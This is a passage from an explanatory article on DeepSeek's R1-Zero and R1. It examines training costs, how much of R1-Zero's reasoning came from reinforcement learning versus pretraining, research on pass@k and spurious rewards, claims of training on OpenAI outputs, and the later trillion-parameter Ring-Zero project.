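The breakdown does not support the idea that avoiding SFT made R1 cheap. R1-Zero, the model without SFT, cost more than twice as much as R1 and its SFT data together. This comparison is a little unfair to R1-Zero, because DeepSeek used outputs from that longer run to train R1. But even if SFT had accounted for the whole $92,000 spent on R1 and its data, removing it would have cut the combined total by less than 2%. The actual saving would have been much smaller, because the $92,000 also covered two rounds of RL.

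BGR also had no figure for o1's training cost to compare with R1's, because OpenAI has not disclosed one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) for o1 too, as VentureBeat explained in its release story and DeepLearning.AI reported from remarks by OpenAI staff. So even if o1 did cost much more, the use of RL could not by itself explain the difference.

DeepSeek made SFT cheaper for R1 but did not remove it from the training. Paying people to write the roughly 600,000 long reasoning examples in R1's second fine-tuning set would certainly have been expensive, and DeepSeek avoided most of that expense by having a model write them. The argument is therefore more reasonable when it is about cost. *Nature*'s press release linked lower training costs to developing reasoning steps through RL instead of human examples, and Science News pointed out that annotating every step of a solution takes a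 lot of human work.

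## How far R1-Zero itself was self-taught

After pretraining, DeepSeek never gave R1-Zero a worked solution to imitate, so the claim about pure RL holds for that model. But people supplied the pretraining text, many of the questions and the answer key, so some coverage was wrong to claim that the model learned to reason without human input. It is harder to say how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from RL and how much the base model could already do. Researchers have been testing this since early 2025, mostly on much smaller models.

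### What people supplied

Most of the human input came in pretraining, from text that DeepSeek took from ordinary web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* says the written-out reasoning in that text enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, which RL could then pick out and reinforce. Elsewhere, the paper says the model develops its strategies "autonomously", which gives pretraining much less credit.

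People also wrote many of the RL questions. DeepSeek's math questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and some of the logic questions were brain teasers from the web. Each question came with a reference answer or a set of tests. A reference answer such as "12" contains no method, so it helps much less than a worked solution would. But over millions of attempts, training reinforced the methods that led the model to these answers.

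The template contributed least, but it still mattered. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested several base models on mathematics questions with and without a template, using another model to judge whether each response attempted an answer. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted an answer least often of the models tested. It did so more often with R1-Zero's template.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

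AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, was much closer to being self-taught. It started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, then beat an earlier champion version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. R1-Zero generated a similar number of answers, about 5.3 million, but it started from a network already trained on trillions of tokens of text.

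R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero also differ in where the reward comes from. The rules of Go determine who won any finished game, so AlphaGo Zero could create its own practice material without limit. R1-Zero's mathematics questions, however, needed reference answers from an outside source.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why RL could hardly train a language model without pretraining. There are vastly more possible texts than lines of play in Go, so an untrained network would almost never write a correct answer for RL to reinforce. Pretraining solves this but also limits what RL can find. Text that differs greatly from the base model's usual output is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL mostly reinforces solutions that the base model was already fairly likely to write.

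DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero on human games, which learned faster but ended up weaker. This resembles DeepSeek's reason for skipping SFT, which was that human examples might narrow what a model tries. But DeepSeek left out only the examples that would have come after pretraining, and R1-Zero had already learned from human solutions in its pretraining text.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

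Some of that text came from other AI models. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's reply to the *Nature* referees denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-generated text already on the web.

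The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek accepts that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly, but denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining.

The allegation matters less for R1-Zero than for R1. R1-Zero had no SFT stage in which it could have imitated OpenAI's reasoning, so any substantial influence must have come through pretraining.

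Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that DeepSeek's reply was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's reviewers, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that its method probably worked well enough without them.

Tunstall's argument is reasonable, but it shows only that DeepSeek did not need those examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it used them. The replications are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, most of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which may have seen many questions paired with answers during pretraining. If so, those models had already received something close to SFT.

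### Reflection before any RL

The same team also tested whether R1-Zero's self-reflection came from RL. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions from the MATH collection, using R1-Zero's template, and checked the answers for self-reflection with a keyword search and a language model. The base model already reflected fairly often, as when it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in an answer about Pascal's triangle.

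R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model on the same questions, which fits the five- to seven-fold rise in reflective words that DeepSeek counted. Some of that rise may be due to longer answers, but RL seems to have strengthened a behavior the base model already had.

The team also found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect most on the hardest questions.

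### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Counting words like "wait" measures reasoning indirectly. Yue and colleagues tested more directly whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in 5% of attempts. After RL, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second one never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, so its pass@100 is about 99%, while the trained model's is 50%. RL has made the model much more reliable but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

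Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL but no SFT. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

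They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during RL. These are its scores on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set:

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

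Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses could inflate such results. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind the base model's rare successes. Five of the six hardest solved problems they could judge had at least one valid solution.

They conclude that current RL methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but do not give it fundamentally new ones. In their tests of distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1-style reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

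This is good evidence about small models and short training runs, but Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero. R1-Zero is about 20 times the size of their largest model, and it trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 450 in the table. They left open whether more RL would change the result.

Pass@256 is also a generous measure of ability, because it counts a problem as solved if even one of 256 attempts is right. A model that succeeds that rarely is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Training it to succeed routinely is a large practical improvement, even if the base model could in principle have found the same solution.

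### Gains from random rewards

A stranger result suggests that RL can raise scores without teaching a model anything about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The gains, in percentage points, were surprisingly similar:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
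|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

This model's habit of writing code partly explains why false rewards helped it. Before RL, it wrote about 65% of its solutions partly as Python code, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the false rewards raised the share of solutions containing code above about 90%, and accuracy rose with it. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a useful habit, mostly gained little from false rewards or got worse.

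The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to the clip in GRPO, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it, while a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel out, but with the clip they favor whatever the model already tended to write.

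Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, describes two alternatives. One is that Qwen had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that stronger models gain more from random rewards, whatever their family, and that the clip's effect is too small to matter. According to the review, the question is still open.

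The prompt may also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave models random rewards for responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. So a prompt can draw out useful behavior, which even random updates can sometimes reinforce.

Effects like these probably don't explain most of R1-Zero's improvement. Its AIME score rose by about 62 points, six times Qwen's gain from random rewards. On AIME 2025, which Qwen could not have seen in pretraining, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

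According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, which was held after the base model's data ended in July 2024. For older tests, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, but it admits that this would not catch paraphrases.

### When RL adds something new

Some researchers have found that RL does extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims this in its title for training that presents questions in a planned order. Such disagreements are hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining covered.

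Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, only on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right.

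On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems were just beyond what pretraining had covered. These had 11 to 14 operations, and the base model usually but not always failed them. RL on much harder problems worked less well because the model had almost no successes to learn from.

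Pretraining also had to provide the basic skills. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data included simple problems set in a second kind of story. RL could carry the model's skills over to that setting, even for problems of 20 operations, when these simple problems made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

These results suggest that the two sides were mostly studying different situations. RL makes a model more reliable on familiar problems, and it can also help the model solve problems slightly beyond them.

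R1-Zero's training probably included both. The base model already solved competition problems some of the time, so many of them were difficult but within its reach. But its pretraining had covered a lot of mathematics. We cannot tell from a tiny model trained on artificial arithmetic how much of R1-Zero's improvement was of each kind.

### Why R1-Zero still matters

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, argues in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) that R1-Zero matters more than R1. It reasons that if developers need experts to write or label chains of thought, progress will be limited by how much of this work people can do. R1-Zero showed that developers can do without this work where a program can check the answers.

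The puzzle scores supported this argument. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, so leaving out SFT lowered the score only slightly. R1-Zero did use nearly twice as many tokens. ARC Prize also found little of the incoherence that DeepSeek had described, but ARC Prize still thought SFT was necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects.

ARC Prize went too far in describing R1-Zero as the prototype of training with "zero human bottlenecks", because someone still has to supply questions with reliable answers. R1-Zero also differs less from R1 than that description suggests, since models wrote most of R1's supervised fine-tuning examples. But R1-Zero was the first to produce long chains of reasoning that DeepSeek could select and edit to make such examples.

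### The method at a trillion parameters

ARC Prize expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero would not need SFT either. The closest test so far is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a project of Renmin University of China and the Chinese technology company Ant Group. The team applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model, using rewards for correct answers and format much like R1-Zero's.

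After this first stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, and 84.2% on AIME 2026. A version with 104 billion parameters scored only 71.2% on AIME 2024 after the same stage. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to explore depends on the knowledge it contains, which again suggests that pretraining matters.

They also discuss whether RL adds new abilities. In their account, training starts with a "discovery" phase, which expands the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase, which makes it more reliable within that range. They describe even the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", so they do not claim that RL built the model's reasoning from nothing.

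The team describes the project's training as free of human-annotated data, but that training also relied on reference answers. The team also shaped how the model reasoned. It designed the first-stage training objective to encourage longer answers, and it raised the length limit in steps from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

Only that first stage used RL without supervised fine-tuning. The model's answers became too long and repetitive, and training became unstable. The team therefore selected the shortest correct answers, had the model cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the edited answers before running two more stages of RL. The finished model has "Zero" in its name, but like R1 it went through supervised fine-tuning.
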